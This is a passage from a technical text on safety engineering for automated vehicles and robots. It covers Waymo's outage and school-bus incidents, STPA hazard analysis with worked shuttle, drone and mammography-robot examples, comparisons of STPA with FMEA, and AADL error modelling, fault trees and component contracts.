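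A power failure breaks this assumption because it causes hundreds of cars to request confirmation at the same time for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, and adding more cars of the same type makes it larger. Past data reveal the danger only if they include a comparable outage. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

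In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticises treating each vehicle as independent rather than as part of a broader system. Some images from the outage showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are stopped in a row, answering the fifth car's request achieves nothing until the first has moved. Smith suspects that poor sorting and assignment of requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He calls this speculation, but Waymo later told the city hearing that it had created a system for prioritising operational problems.

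Smith also questions what counts as a safe stop. He says a system that just pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably level 3 on the usual automation scale, not level 4. Level 3 requires a person who is ready to take over, while a level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state by itself.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power failure. Cars there then no longer need to contact an assistant at dark signals, a company official said in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In the example, this would remove nearly all the additional requests, more cheaply than any realistic increase in staff could.

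The remedy also removes a human check. Some signals in a marked region may still work, and a car that fails to detect a red light because of low sun might treat the signal as unpowered and cross without requesting help. Waymo now relies on correct region boundaries and on its cars recognising which signals are off. The marking also covers only power failures, so an earthquake or a flood could still cause many cars to request help with other problems at once.

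### The school bus in Austin

Too few answers caused the trouble in San Francisco, but a prompt answer from a remote helper can also be wrong. One such case, in Austin, Texas, came after Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally.

An interaction between two software functions had caused some of the earlier incidents. Waymo's cars have a function that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, this function caused no such incidents until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

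Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and issued a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. The company considered the changes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a school bus stopped in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026 to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car without passengers approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.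 Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered. Nobody was hurt.

The recall addressed cars that wrongly decided to make way for a bus. In January, the car stopped, sent a query to the remote assistant, and drove on only after receiving an answer. Correcting the earlier fault would not necessarily prevent this one.

NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the recall was adequate and what caused the later incidents, most of which happened after Waymo had declared the update complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six.

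St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026. This suggests an improvement, but schools were closed for part of that time, and citations depend on someone noticing the violation. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The board's preliminary account does not name a probable cause.

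### Does "human error" explain it?

"Human error" accurately describes the remote assistant's wrong answer to a factual question. It does not explain why the error was likely or why a one-word answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" is the correct answer if either condition is false, so the car could not tell which one the assistant had rejected. The wording also made a hasty "No" dangerous. If the question had been whether it was safe to pass, the same answer would have kept the car in place.

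The NTSB has not published what the assistant saw. A flashing light can look dark in a single image, and the three vehicles that passed between the car and the bus could have briefly hidden the stop arms. An assistant who saw other traffic passing the bus might also have concluded that the bus's signals were off. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. That seems less likely, since the usual delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 ms and the stop arms stayed out until after the car had passed.

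The most important design question may be how much weight the car gave to the remote assistant's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car was 90% sure the signals were active, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly once in 100 cases. After a "No", there is still an 8% chance that the signals are active. If the car was 99% sure beforehand, the chance is 50%. In either case, driving on is a bad decision when children may be crossing and the alternative is a short wait.

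Waymo's cars can reject advice from remote helpers, and Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this protection. The protection may be too narrow. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but the lane next to a school bus may be empty until a child steps out. While the lane is empty, a collision check would find no reason to reject the advice.

Asking a second assistant would help if the two assistants made mistakes independently, but both may misread the same poor image. It would also double the number of these requests, which could lengthen the queue in an emergency. A rule that keeps the car stopped while it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the assistants answer, would need no extra staff, but a false detection could then leave the car stuck.

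How a company responds to mistakes affects whether it finds such flaws. Waymo told Markey that it evaluates assistants on correctness and handling time, and that mistakes lead to "instant decertification" and remedial training. Waymo also audits its procedures, but if a question is ambiguous, retraining one assistant leaves the next to face the same question. Aurora says it investigates the causes of errors and may change its tools as a result. At Three Mile Island, the control panel displayed a command instead of the valve's position, so even better-trained operators would have seen the wrong information.

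Even very good assistants will make mistakes. In the example with 800 cars, assistants who err once in 1,000 answers would give about ten wrong ones on a normal day.

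## Finding unsafe interactions with a model of the control structure

The planner's path, the monitor's alarm and the remote assistant's answer all affect the shuttle's brakes. Any of them can be dangerous in combination with another, even if it is sensible on its own.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Suppose the planner steers around a parked car on a wet road, which takes a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². The monitor classifies the path as too close to the car and brakes at 4 m/s². The wet tyres can supply about 5 m/s² in any direction, which is enough for either manoeuvre alone. But braking and steering forces act at right angles, so doing both at once requires $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$ m/s², and the shuttle slides.

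Engineers often look for hazards by listing how each component could fail and tracing the effects. This method would identify a leaking brake line or a blocked camera as a hazard, but it would probably miss this accident, because the planner, monitor, brakes and tyres all met their specifications.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control actions, the commands that one part of a system gives another. Analysts look for situations in which a command would be dangerous, whether or not anything has broken. *Missing no Interaction*, for example, applied STPA to an automated driving system at the supplier Continental to find hazardous interactions that involve no malfunction.

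*Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides STPA into four steps: defining losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions and working out what could cause them. Analysts then turn the results into safety constraints.

### Losses, hazards and controllers

A loss is an outcome that the designers want to prevent, such as an injury. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, according to the criteria that Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, take from Leveson's handbook. The shuttle's hazards could include:

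- **H1:** The shuttle is too close to a person or object to stop in time.
- **H2:** The shuttle moves into a space that someone else occupies.
- **H3:** The shuttle loses its grip on the road.
- **H4:** The shuttle stands where other traffic could hit it.

A missed detection does not belong on this list, because it is a cause within one component. Nor does rain, which designers cannot prevent.

The next step is to draw who controls what and which feedback they receive. Suppose the monitor can order the shuttle to pull over as well as to stop, and the remote assistant can request either action or release a stopped shuttle. All three controllers then act on the same brakes:

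| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | path and speed, including braking and pulling over | tracked obstacles, the shuttle's speed |
| Monitor | stop, pull over | tracked obstacles, the planner's path, fault warnings |
| Remote assistant | stop, pull over, proceed | camera images, the planner's question |

Each controller relies on a process model, which represents the thing it controls. The monitor's process model includes the positions of nearby obstacles, and the remote assistant's is what that person believes about the scene. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* treats both a doctor and an AI system as controllers, and names incomplete feedback and excessive trust in automation as possible causes of unsafe actions. Both causes could also affect a remote assistant.

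The table shows two gaps. The planner receives no signal that the monitor has taken over the brakes, so it may continue steering as if the shuttle were not slowing down. Also, no rule defines whose command takes priority if the assistant issues a "proceed" command while the monitor is braking. Uber's test car had a similar gap between its own braking system and Volvo's.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

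Analysts examine each command in four ways. A command can be unsafe because a controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration. For the shuttle, some of the answers might be:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Brake | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not brake for a pedestrian about to enter its path (H1). | The monitor leaves a broken-down shuttle rolling to a stop in a fast lane (H4). |
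| Given in the wrong situation | The monitor brakes while the planner is swerving on a wet road (H3). | The monitor orders a pull-over with a cyclist beside the shuttle (H2). |
| Wrong time or order | The planner brakes when the pedestrian is already closer than the stopping distance (H1). | The assistant requests a pull-over after another car has taken the space (H2). |
| Wrong duration | The assistant releases the brakes before a pedestrian has finished crossing (H1). | The planner ends the manoeuvre halfway, leaving the shuttle across the lane (H4). |

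Each entry names a controller, a command and a situation. A command such as "pull over" is unsafe only in certain situations, as when Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. With three controllers, two commands and four kinds of unsafe action, the analysts have 24 combinations to consider, and each may be dangerous in several situations.

### A cyclist in the wrong place

For example, the monitor might order the shuttle to pull over while a cyclist is beside it. The analysts have to explain how this could happen, preferably without assuming that something is broken.

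The shuttle is driving at 10 m/s and overtakes a cyclist riding at 6 m/s near the kerb. When the cyclist is level with the front bumper, she leaves the camera's view. The tracker's last report correctly shows her falling behind at 4 m/s. As its specification requires, the monitor estimates the positions of unseen objects from their last reported relative speed, so it calculates her position as if she keeps falling behind at this rate.

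At the same moment, the planner starts braking at 2 m/s² for a red light. The cyclist keeps riding at 6 m/s, and the monitor's estimate becomes increasingly wrong:

| Time since last sighting | Actual distance behind the front bumper | Monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 4 m | 8 m |
| 3 s | 3 m | 12 m |

After three seconds, a sensor warns that the battery is overheating, and the monitor correctly decides that the shuttle should leave traffic. Because the shuttle is 6 m long, the monitor calculates that the cyclist is 6 m behind the rear bumper and orders the shuttle to pull over. She is actually beside the doors, and the shuttle steers into her.

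The tracker's report, the planner's decision to brake and the battery warning were all correct. The monitor followed its specification, which works only at constant speed. Asking a remote assistant for confirmation would not help, because an assistant who received the same forward-facing images would not see the cyclist either.

A constraint such as "the monitor must know where cyclists are" would be too vague to test. The analysts can derive a better one from the manoeuvre. If the shuttle takes three seconds to stop from 4 m/s, it travels 6 m, while the cyclist travels 18 m and gains 12 m on it. She needs another 6 m to stop if she brakes at 3 m/s². Sensor data that are 0.2 seconds old add 0.4 m. This makes 18.4 m, which the analysts might round up to 20 m:

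> The monitor may order a pull-over only if, within the last 0.2 seconds, sensors have measured the strip beside the kerb from 10 m ahead of the shuttle to 20 m behind it and found it empty.

The monitor therefore needs a new feedback signal, for instance from a radar facing sideways and backwards. The signal must include the measurement time and distinguish "empty" from "not measured". Engineers can test the constraint with a dummy cyclist by triggering the battery warning at different moments and checking that the shuttle never starts to pull over while the dummy is in the strip. Faster cyclists would require a longer strip.

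Under this constraint, a steady stream of cyclists could keep a shuttle with an overheating battery in traffic. The analysts have to return to the table, which also lists the monitor's failure to order "pull over" as unsafe. They might let the shuttle stop in its lane, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors on the side away from traffic.

### What changes when a controller is learned

An analyst can find the monitor's mistake by reading its specification. If a neural network made the same decision, there might be no line of code or stored number that represents the cyclist's position, because the network's process model is implicit in its weights. The analyst can observe that the vehicle pulled over but may not be able to find out where the network estimated the cyclist to be.

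A learned controller may do worse in conditions unlike its training, so "brakes too late" could be an unsafe action at dusk in the rain but not on a dry summer day. Analysts therefore have to include the range of training conditions when they describe the situation.

Retraining can make part of the analysis obsolete. The hazards and the list of unsafe commands should still apply if the new network has the same task and connections. But the explanations of why the network might give an unsafe command, and any tests of how often it does, apply to the old network. An update can also affect other components, as it did in some of the incidents where Waymo's cars passed school buses.

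*From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that analysts need to adapt STPA to the type of AI, because the same step requires different questions for a simple linear model, a reinforcement-learning agent and an opaque generative model. Its analysis also includes people outside the machine, such as those who select the training data. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) also adapts STPA, in a version called DeepSTPA that models the network's development and internal functions in more detail. DeepSTPA uncovered more hazards than ordinary STPA, but was more complex and took longer.

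Analysts can also concentrate on the parts around the network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed a neural network that controls an aircraft within limits enforced by a runtime monitor. The analysis produced safety requirements for the monitor and scenarios in which one cause affects several parts. Engineers can check a conventional monitor against such requirements without interpreting the network.

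### RL-STPA and a drone in the wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Analysing every possible combination of observation and action would take far too much computation. They keep the first step, defining losses and hazards, but change the others:

1. Instead of drawing the controllers inside the policy, analysts divide its mission into phases.
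2. They identify unsafe actions for each phase.
3. They test each phase with disturbances such as sensor noise, delayed images, slow motors, fog and wind, and look for patterns in the failures.
4. They use the results to limit where the machine may operate, or to change its training.
5. They retrain the policy and repeat the analysis.

They tried this on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package in a forest. The drone could fly at up to 15 m/s and had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. After 20 million training steps, they divided its mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance.

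Their four unsafe actions were failing to avoid an obstacle, dodging when there was none, dodging too late and not dodging strongly enough. The last one does not fit neatly into STPA's usual categories, so they put it under wrong duration. The drone's success rate in getting past a tree fell as the wind increased:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
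| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to dodging too weakly or too strongly.

The most useful finding may be that the drone sometimes came within 0.25 m of the tree, even with only one tree and no wind. It never crashed in these flights, but by the team's definition it had entered a hazardous state. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have missed this.

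This also makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the policy is safe in conditions close to its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. The sample was small as well. A drone that completes 20 out of 20 flights could still have a true failure rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

Senczyszyn and colleagues then added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results of the retraining for a later paper. The case study therefore shows how the method finds weaknesses, but does not show that it removes them. Replacing the control structure with mission phases suits a drone with a single policy, but would not reveal conflicts between a planner, a monitor and a remote assistant unless analysts also drew the control structure around the policy.

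### A robot that helps with mammograms

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) includes people in the control structure. Its prototype, MammoBot, has two robotic arms that support patients who cannot hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold patients in position because of the radiation. The robot estimates the patient's posture from thermal images and measures the force its arms apply.

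The team worked with radiographers, robot engineers and a charity for people with spinal injuries to map the examination as eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They then used two methods, each for a different task.

The first was SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). For each stage, the team considered what would happen if an action did not occur, occurred without reason, came too early or too late, or used a wrong value. Many of the problems they found concerned timing, especially while the robot was determining the patient's posture, moving its arms or waiting for the X-ray. Wrong values often came from calibration, configuration or badly chosen thresholds.

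The team used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient. A radiographer might accept a posture before it is stable, approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or trigger the X-ray too early. A patient might misunderstand an instruction, fail to report discomfort, or move before the robot has returned to a safe position. The team also identified seven errors that could occur at several stages, including forgetting a step, misreading the system's status, and trusting the automation too much.

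Considering radiographers and patients separately led to different remedies. Radiographers' errors mostly involved timing, attention and interpretation, so the team proposed clearer feedback and confirmation in stages. Patients' errors often came from discomfort or difficulty communicating, so they needed easier ways to interrupt the robot. Training patients would achieve little, because each may encounter the robot only once every three years.

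The two analyses led to changes in existing requirements and added seven new ones. The original specification required the robot to respond to a radiographer's command within one second. The revised version allows the robot to carry out a command only after confirming that the patient is ready and the posture is valid, and the one-second limit starts at that confirmation. A separate requirement lets either the radiographer or the patient stop the session immediately. The new requirements include a waiting period after each change of posture and a fresh check after every interruption.

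Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misunderstandings rather than broken components. This finding supports analysing the people and the robot together. The team deliberately assigned human errors to STPA, so the study does not show that SHARD would have missed them. An earlier analysis, *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, also used STPA for user errors and warned that analysts must adapt it to the task and expect to assess more variables than with traditional methods.

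### Does STPA find more than a list of failures?

A fairer comparison applies both methods to the same system. Two studies give counts, although neither covers a learned function in a physical machine:

| Study and system | Failure-modes analysis | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Sulaman and colleagues, collision avoidance in a car | 21 hazards | 22 hazards |
| Rismani and colleagues, preparing data for an image generator | 22 failure modes | 22 unsafe control actions |
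| Rismani and colleagues, combining the generator with content filters | 14 failure modes | 16 unsafe control actions |

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that 13 hazards appeared in both analyses, eight only in the failure-modes analysis and nine only in STPA. Their detailed list gives a slightly different split, with 11 hazards unique to STPA. The other 11 STPA hazards match 13 failure modes, because two of them each correspond to two failure modes.

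The hazards split less neatly between STPA and the failure-modes analysis than theory would suggest. Only the STPA listed unwanted automatic braking after a false signal, while the failure-modes analysis alone listed two problems of timing and shared control: a slow operating system and a failed switch between automatic and manual braking. The STPA gave more detailed causes, though, including delayed communication.

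One author carried out the STPA and another the failure-modes analysis, so some of the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. The STPA analyst had about five years of research experience, while the other had 20 years in industry. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods produce similar results.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA and FMEA to an AI product with no physical machine. The same person led both analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each. Both showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words. Only STPA covered the relationship between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements too late for another to use them. Neither list of problems was meant to be complete, so the nearly equal totals are weak evidence of which method finds more.

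In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those who used failure-modes analysis, but took 22 minutes longer on average. Zhong and colleagues at the carmaker BYD rate STPA excellent for interactions between components but medium for component reliability, for which they rate failure-modes analysis excellent.

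Other comparisons also favour using more than one method. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies that found STPA best at covering the most important hazards of autonomous ships. It also cites a study on mobile robots that preferred STPA but still recommended a second method. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, consider combining four methods for automatic emergency brakes.

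### Objections and replies

STPA depends heavily on the analysts. If they leave the remote assistant out of the control structure, they will not find any of the assistant's unsafe commands. The four kinds of unsafe action give less experienced analysts a systematic way to search, but they do not show whether the control structure is complete. Completing it is especially difficult when a carmaker and its suppliers each know only part of the vehicle. *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2024) is an interview study of STPA in this setting.

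The results can also become unmanageable. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) analyses a treatment in which hospital staff adjust the radiation plan while the patient is on the table. It identifies 496 ways in which 119 control actions could be unsafe. The team met monthly for a year, and each member spent several more hours working between meetings.

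Analysts can prioritize the unsafe actions they find. Foote and colleagues set aside 257 unsafe actions because existing checks should detect them, leaving 239. Zhong and colleagues rank unsafe actions by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a ranking method and applies it to electric aircraft that take off vertically.

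Setting priorities can cause analysts to miss the kind of unsafe interaction that STPA is meant to find. Rushing accounted for 17% of the causes that Foote and colleagues identified. Staff who are rushing may also rush the check that should catch their mistake, so an unsafe action on the "detectable" list may be less detectable than it seems.

STPA also provides no probabilities. Kaloudi and Li (2021), in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, compared four methods for a swarm of drones. They found that a version of STPA could analyse interactions and feedback that a component-based method missed, but could not handle uncertainty. Defenders of STPA can reply that a design mistake doesn't have a failure rate the way a worn bearing does. The monitor in the cyclist example makes the same error every time the shuttle slows down in that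 situation.

That reply is sound for finding hazards, but engineers still need probabilities to choose between them. Ordering a vehicle to pull over may injure a hidden cyclist, while withholding the order may keep passengers inside when the battery is about to catch fire. The better choice depends on how likely each outcome is. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore combines STPA with a conventional risk assessment, which links unsafe commands to possible losses and measures of risk.

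The most serious objection to STPA is that there is little evidence it prevents accidents. The comparisons count hazards identified on paper, and finding more hazards does not necessarily make a machine safer. Foote and colleagues introduced staff training, team meetings before treatment and additional reviews, but could not measure the effect on error rates because they changed the workflow and the analysis at the same time. They say the measures raised awareness and reduced the impact of unsafe actions, but did not prevent those actions.

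Serious accidents are rare, so comparing accident rates directly could take many years. Analysts could instead check their predictions against smaller incidents. Foote and colleagues describe another hospital team that did this for a failure-modes analysis of the same type of treatment system. After a year of reported safety events, the team found that some of its concerns did not apply and that it had not anticipated several real failures. The same check on an STPA would show which unsafe actions the analysts had missed.

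## Tracing errors and delays through an architecture model

An STPA control structure shows commands and feedback, but usually not which processor runs the monitor or how old the monitor's data are. Engineers need these details to trace a late or wrong value through a system. An architecture model records them in a form that software can analyse.

### What the model records

The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a standardised notation for such models. It distinguishes software components, such as processes and threads, from the platform that executes them, such as processors, memory and buses, as *Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures* (2026) explains. Engineers then bind each software component to the hardware it runs on. Part of the shuttle's model might contain this information:

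| Component | Runs | Bound to | Sends its output over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | for every new image | graphics processor, core 1 | shared memory |
| Tracker | every 50 ms | core 2 | shared memory |
| Planner | every 100 ms | core 1 | vehicle bus |
| Monitor | every 100 ms | core 1 | vehicle bus |
| Brake controller | every 10 ms | brake computer | wires to the brakes |

The table shows that the planner and the monitor share a core, whereas a block diagram would show them as separate boxes. If engineers add response times, a tool can also recalculate the shuttle's latency bound after every design change.

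In *Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2*, Feiler, Hudak and colleagues (2016) explain that tracing errors through an architecture model is worth the effort because many design errors surface only when engineers assemble the system. These errors surface late because components rest on different assumptions about units, data rates or shared resources. Citing a 2002 source, they estimate that correcting errors found at this stage can account for up to 70% of software costs.

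### What each component does with an error

The error-model annex, an extension of AADL, lets engineers declare which errors a component can send to others. It comes with a list of error types, several of which fit the shuttle's detector:

| Error | Name in the annex | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrives | ItemOmission | no list of detections for one image |
| Late output | LateDelivery | the list arrives 130 ms after the image instead of 30 ms |
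| Recognisably wrong value | OutOfRange | a pedestrian is −34 m ahead |
| Plausible wrong value | UndetectableValueError | a pedestrian is missing from the list |
| Bias | OutOfCalibration | every distance is 0.4 m too long |

A missing pedestrian does not count as an omission, because the list itself arrives and looks normal.

For each component that receives an error, engineers declare whether it stops the error, passes it on or turns it into a different one. The annex calls a component that stops an error a sink, and a route through a component a path. A component where an error begins is a source. The shuttle's engineers might declare:

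| Error from the detector | Tracker | Planner | Brake controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | stops it by extrapolating earlier positions | – | – |
| Late list | turns it into a plausible wrong position | turns it into too high a speed | passes it on |
| Impossible distance | stops it by discarding the value | – | – |
| Missing pedestrian | passes it on | turns it into too high a speed | passes it on |
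| Distances 0.4 m too long | passes it on | turns it into too high a speed | passes it on |

In the annex's notation, the tracker's first two entries look like this:

```
missing: error sink detections {ItemOmission};
late: error path detections {LateDelivery} -> positions {UndetectableValueError};
```

### How a late detection becomes a wrong position

Suppose the tracker treats every list as describing an image taken 30 ms ago and corrects the distances for the shuttle's motion since then. In a crowded street, a parked car is 34 m ahead when the camera takes an image, and the list arrives 130 ms later. By then the shuttle has driven 1.95 m, so the car is 32.05 m away. The tracker subtracts only 0.45 m and reports 33.55 m.

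No later component can recognise the delay from this number. A range check would accept 33.55 m, and a check for missed deadlines would not reveal the delay, as with the watchdog described earlier.

If the delay persists, the planner will brake too late. The shuttle needs 28.1 m to stop, so if the planner aims to stop 1 m short of the car, it starts braking at a reported distance of 29.1 m. The car is really 27.6 m away at that point, so the shuttle hits it at about 2 m/s.

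The delay should be corrected in the tracker, the last component that could still detect it. If the detector passes on the time the camera took each image, the tracker can subtract the full 1.95 m. The engineers can then replace the path from "late" to "wrong position" with one from "late" to "less certain position", since a moving pedestrian may have changed direction during the delay.

### Finding errors that nobody handles

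A tool can compare the errors that one component may send with those that the next one expects. If $E_{\text{out}}$ contains the first component's declared errors and $E_{\text{in}}$ the errors the second is prepared for, the check is

$$E_{\text{out}} \subseteq E_{\text{in}}.$$

If the planner's developers prepared only for missing positions, the tool lists wrong but plausible positions and biased positions as unhandled, because the tracker can send those too.

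Feiler and colleagues describe a case based on a real aircraft. A navigation unit supplied airspeed data to a flight management system, whose designers had planned for a loss of data. In a vibration test, two circuit boards in the navigation unit touched and briefly corrupted the airspeed values. The engineer who found the cause assumed that the original safety assessment had covered such errors. The engineer's only change in the example is to add "corrupted data" to the navigation unit's model. At the next routine check, the tool reports that the flight management system does not handle this error.

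This check can give false reassurance, because the planner's developers could remove both warnings by adding the two error types to the planner's list without changing how the planner works. Reviewers therefore need to ask what the planner does when it receives a wrong position and cannot detect the error.

The annex lets engineers declare that a component does not send a particular error, so a tool can distinguish this from an error type that nobody considered. If engineers declare no paths or sinks for a component, the impact analysis assumes that every incoming error reaches every output.

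### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all must occur. Tools can generate such a tree by following the declared error paths in reverse.

Suppose the shuttle fails to brake for an obstacle only if the planner chooses the wrong speed and the monitor also fails to intervene. These two events meet at an AND gate, but some of the causes below it affect both sides:

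| Cause | Affects the planner | Affects the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the planner's software | yes | no |
| Error in the monitor's software | no | yes |
| Wrong positions from the tracker | yes | yes |
| Calculation error in core 1 | yes | yes |

The first two causes must occur together, while either of the last two is enough on its own. A careful reader could find the tracker in a block diagram, because lines connect it to both components. The processor core appears among the causes only because the engineers recorded the bindings. Feiler and colleagues treat each binding as a path by which a hardware error can reach every task on that hardware. A worked example from the Software Engineering Institute (2014) uses bindings this way to trace a hardware failure into software.

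A shared core can cancel most of the benefit of a monitor. If the planner and the monitor each fail independently in one hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If an error in core 1 also makes both fail once in a million hours, the combined failure becomes about 100 times as frequent. Moving the monitor to another processor removes this cause, but the planner and the monitor still depend on the same tracker.

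### Failure-modes analysis for learned functions

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. Engineers list each component's functions and how each could fail, then work out the effects, causes and safeguards. Feiler and colleagues note that experts who do this by hand usually trace only one or two levels of effects. The first-level effect of the late detection is a wrong position, and the second is a wrong speed. The collision comes later, so an analysis that stopped at the second level might not show how serious the delay is.

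Carmakers commonly use a handbook that lists seven failure modes. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adapts these to systems with AI components. It adds an eighth, "early function", and distinguishes categorical outputs from continuous ones.

Their test case was a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Its AI function reports the speed limit, which is a category, and the distance to the sign, which is a continuous quantity. Some examples show how the modes could apply:

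| Failure mode | Speed limit | Distance to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| No function | no limit reported | no distance reported |
| Partial function | 50 read as 30 | distance too short |
| Degraded function | not used | error grows over time |
| Intermittent function | limit appears and disappears | distance appears and disappears |
| Unintended function | limit reported without a sign | distance reported without a sign |
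| Exceeding function | not used | distance too long |
| Delayed function | limit arrives after the sign | distance arrives too late to use |
| Early function (new) | limit arrives before it should | distance arrives before it should |

Campean and colleagues leave out "degraded" and "exceeding" for categories because a category is either right or wrong. This makes the classification more consistent but groups very different mistakes together, so engineers have to separate them when they consider the effects. For example, reading a speed limit of 50 as 30 may cause sudden braking, while reading it as 120 may cause dangerous speeding.

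Teams could already record early outputs, but some might classify them as "unintended" and others as "intermittent". The new mode gives them a single name. It also prompts engineers to consider early outputs, much as STPA prompts them to consider premature commands.

The extension may still miss faults at an interface. Under the handbook's rules, analysts count a wrong input as a failure of the function that supplied it. If the detector's specification allows a delay of 130 ms but the tracker's calculations are based on 30 ms, a detector that takes 130 ms has not failed, and the tracker's analysts may assume that the input is correct. Campean and colleagues tested their categories on only one proposed feature and did not compare the results with an ordinary FMEA. Their case therefore shows that the extended list is usable, but not that it finds more failures.

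### A contract between the detector and the tracker

Contracts, which record each component's assumptions and guarantees, deal with this gap directly. For two connected components, engineers check that the sender's guarantee $G$ implies the receiver's assumption $A$:

$$G_{\text{detector}} \Rightarrow A_{\text{tracker}}.$$

Written out for the shuttle, the two sides might look like this:

| Property | Detector guarantees | Tracker assumes | Compatible? |
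|---|---|---|---|
| Range of distances | 1 to 100 m | 0 to 150 m | yes |
| Time between lists | 33 ms or more | exactly 50 ms | no |
| Age of a list on arrival | up to 130 ms | exactly 30 ms | no |
| Reference point | camera | front bumper | no |
| Distance error | at most 1 m in 95% of cases | at most 1 m always | no |

Each component could pass its own tests despite these four mismatches. Timestamps resolve the two timing mismatches, because the tracker no longer has to assume a fixed interval or age. Subtracting the 1.5 m between the camera and the bumper resolves the third. The last is harder to resolve, because the detector's developers cannot honestly promise that it will always behave as required.

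AGREE, an extension of the AADL tool OSATE, automates such checks. According to *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), it translates the model and its contracts into a formal language and uses a model checker, which searches for violations of a requirement. It can analyse a large system level by level because it needs only the contracts of a component's parts, not their code.

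Reasoning about a control loop can become circular. The tracker might guarantee accurate positions if the shuttle brakes gently, while the planner guarantees gentle braking if the positions are accurate. Each guarantee would then depend on the other, and both could fail together. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) explains that AGREE rules out such circular proofs by putting components in a fixed order.

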